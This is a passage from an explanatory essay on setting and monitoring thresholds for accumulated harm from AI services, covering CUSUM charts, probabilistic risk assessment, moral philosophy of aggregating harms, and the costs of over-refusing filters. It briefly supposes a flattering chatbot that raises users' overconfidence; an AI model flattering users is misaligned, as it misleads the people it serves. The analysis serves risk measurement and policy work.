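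A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM chart, is a standard way to detect a small but lasting rise in a count like this. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day, the developer adds the new errors to a running total and subtracts an allowance slightly larger than the normal number. If the result is negative, it becomes zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's errors − allowance).

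The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose a developer checks the same number of answers every day and normally finds 10 errors. To detect a rise to 14, the developer uses an allowance of 12 and an alarm level of 15.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 9 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 17 |

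The alarm sounds on the eighth day, although no single day had an unusual number of errors. A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day with 20 or more errors. It takes 13 days on average to detect a rise to an average of 14 errors a day, and it gives a false alarm about every 290 days. The CUSUM chart takes about eight days on average and gives a false alarm only every two to three years.

These figures assume that errors are independent. Pan and colleagues recommend this general kind of monitoring but caution that successive observations from an AI system often depend on one another. Clusters of errors would then set off more false alarms, so the developer would have to raise the alarm level and accept slower detection.

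A CUSUM chart detects a change in the error rate. It gives no signal if the rate was too high from the beginning, so the developer also needs a plain count to compare with the yearly limit. That count varies by chance. Even if severe harms are independent, a developer can be 95% confident that the true average is below 10 a year only if it counted four or fewer in the past year. A count of five or six would be under the limit but would not be enough to show that the true average is too.

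Safeguards need checking too, because a filter that has stopped working may give no sign of it. Under an FAA rule of thumb for hidden failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could stay hidden should not exceed one in 1,000. By that standard, a filter that silently fails once in 10,000 hours needs testing at least every 10 hours.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

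Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of rare disasters. They break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI models.

Assessors work through lists of the model's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of access, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios tracing step by step how it could lead to harm. They rate each scenario's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood over a stated period from 0 to 8, where one level usually means a factor of ten. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands suit the evidence, since nobody can say whether an unprecedented event has a 2% or a 3% chance.

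The method lists most of the ways small errors become large harms, including small harms that accumulate, unlikely events that become likely over time, and correlated decisions whose effects appear only across many users. One of the paper's examples is a biased medical system whose small errors add up for one group of patients and then spread as other hospitals adopt similar models.

The final report card, however, gives only the highest risk level that any scenario received and does not add the risks together. Suppose an assessor finds 20 independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance a year of killing somebody. Each has a risk level of 3, so the report card gives 3. But the chance that at least one of them happens in a year is 9.5%, which would be level 4 if the assessor had treated them as one scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that lower risks do not dilute the highest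 one. That is a good argument against averaging but not against adding, because a sum is never smaller than its largest part. Their method also produces a table of how many scenarios fall into each band, which a reader could use to estimate a rough total.

Whether minor harms count depends on how assessors define a scenario. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage. An error that costs a million people $20 each reaches that level if assessors treat it as one scenario, but not if they treat each person's loss as a separate scenario.

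The severity scale also shows how hard it is to keep a consistent exchange rate between deaths and damage. The thresholds at four of the six levels imply that one death is equivalent to $10 million in damage. The fourth level starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which implies $1 million per death, and the highest level implies $800,000. Anyone who added up harms using these levels would value a death differently depending on how many other people died.

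Bayesian networks are an alternative that handles shared causes better. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. The chances that a filter and a human reviewer fail could both depend on whether an answer is unusually persuasive, so the calculation would include their joint failures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set thresholds for cyberattacks. The main difficulty is filling in the probabilities, which often have to come from experts' guesses.

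There is no agreed best method yet. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues list open questions about nearly every stage, from the choice of data to who should check the results. Their paper concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It leaves out risks such as biased decisions and job losses, where small harms are more likely to accumulate. Most company thresholds don't include probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they state the risk they will tolerate as a severity multiplied by a probability. One company that referred only to "severe public safety risks" scored 0% on that criterion.

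### Can trivial harms add up to a serious one?

A threshold for total harm assumes that small harms can be added together. Philosophers disagree about when this is true.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case for judging acts by the harm they cause together. Each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end it is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

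Some philosophers want to explain what is wrong with a single press. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that some press must make the victim's pain noticeably worse, since otherwise the pain would never become severe. Each torturer therefore risks making that difference. Julia Nefsky (2011) replies that there may be no such press, just as there may be no single grain that turns some sand into a heap.

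Everyone in this dispute agrees that the victims end up in severe pain, so a threshold for total harm can be set without settling who is right. The dispute matters more for a company whose product adds an unnoticeable amount to a harm that many products cause together. On Parfit's view, the company cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody would notice if it stopped.

Parfit's victims each suffer severely. Adding up trivial harms to different people is harder to justify. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

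Alastair Norcross defends the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997). A lower speed limit would save some lives and slightly delay many people, but few of us think it wrong to allow faster driving. We seem to accept that enough small inconveniences can outweigh a death. One could reply that drivers share both the risk and the benefit, whereas Jones alone suffers for other people's entertainment.

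Alex Voorhoeve argues in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that harms to many people can together outweigh a worse harm to one person, but only if each lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant when compared with the worse one. On this view, many cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of sore throats could.

For AI, this dispute is mainly about how much weight to give each kind of harm. A developer who converts every harm into hours or money accepts Norcross's view, perhaps without noticing. A developer who sets separate limits for severe and minor harms can still agree with Scanlon, because limiting total wasted time doesn't imply that it could ever outweigh a life. The conflict returns when the developer has only one team of engineers and must decide which problem to fix first.

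### Effects that fade

Psychologists have a related dispute about facts rather than values. Many of their experiments find very small effects, and they disagree about whether these effects build up in ordinary life.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that small effects often add up. A correlation of 0.05 between a trait and a single event explains almost nothing about that event, but it could matter after many repetitions. They cite Robert Abelson's calculation that a baseball batter's skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in the result of one turn at bat, though skill makes an obvious difference over a season of several hundred turns.

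In *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, Farid Anvari and colleagues (2023) object that researchers cannot assume without evidence that effects accumulate, because people get used to things and other influences may push in the opposite direction.

Suppose each conversation with a flattering chatbot raises a user's overconfidence by 0.1 points on some scale. With one conversation a day, the total after a year is 36.5 points if none of the effect fades. If 10% of the accumulated effect fades between conversations, the total never exceeds one point. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases by studying single conversations.

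Whether total harm can be estimated by multiplying the effect of one answer by the number of answers depends on the kind of harm. Stolen money and lost hours add up unless somebody gives them back. Changes in beliefs, habits and mood may grow, level off or disappear, and only studies that follow people over time can show which. For these changes, a threshold should apply to what is measured in people after months of use, not to a multiplied estimate.

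### The cost of too much caution

A limit on harm encourages developers to refuse requests, and refusals can also do harm. Suppose the service with 100 billion answers a year adds a filter that prevents five severe harms but wrongly blocks 1% of its answers, or one billion. If users lose one minute for each blocked answer, they lose almost 17 million hours in total. If one in 100 million of the blocked answers would have prevented a severe harm, for example by telling someone to call an ambulance, the filter prevents five severe harms but causes 10.

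If the developer counted only bad answers toward the threshold, this filter would look like a success. The developer would need to include wrongful refusals in the same total, measured in the same units as other errors. This is difficult because people who never received useful advice rarely know what it would have been. The developer could at least switch the filter on for a random half of users and compare how the two groups fared, though detecting such rare severe harms would require an enormous trial.

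A threshold can also discourage developers from looking for errors. If a developer improves its detector so that it finds 40% of errors instead of 20%, the recorded total doubles although the service is no worse. A regulator could have outsiders grade a random sample of answers to estimate the share of errors the detector misses. The threshold would then apply to a total corrected for missed errors, so a better detector would not count against the developer.

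### Harm divided among many products

A company can easily avoid a per-product limit. If each product may cause 10 severe harms a year, the company can split one service into ten products that each cause nine, for a total of 90, without exceeding any limit. The same total could arise without bad faith if ten independent companies built on the same model without knowing about one another.

Aviation has a partial answer. In a worked example, the FAA adds the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that could lead to one catastrophic failure condition, and the total must meet the one-in-a-billion limit. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the limit by assessing each cause of the failure separately. The equivalent for AI would be to add up the harm from every product that uses a given model, or from every product that one company sells.

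A limit on the rate of harm per answer would also stop a company from evading the threshold by splitting a service in two, because the split leaves the rate unchanged. But the company can lower its average rate by adding harmless answers. If a service doubles its number of answers by greeting every user, its rate of harm per answer halves. Limiting both the company's total harm and the rate of harm for each kind of use would prevent both tactics.

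Under either limit, total harm can still grow as the number of companies grows. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among companies, as some governments do with pollution permits. Equal shares would favour small companies, while shares in proportion to use would favour large ones. Before setting an industry limit, the regulator would also need common definitions of an error, its severity and its exposure, so that every company counts errors in the same way.
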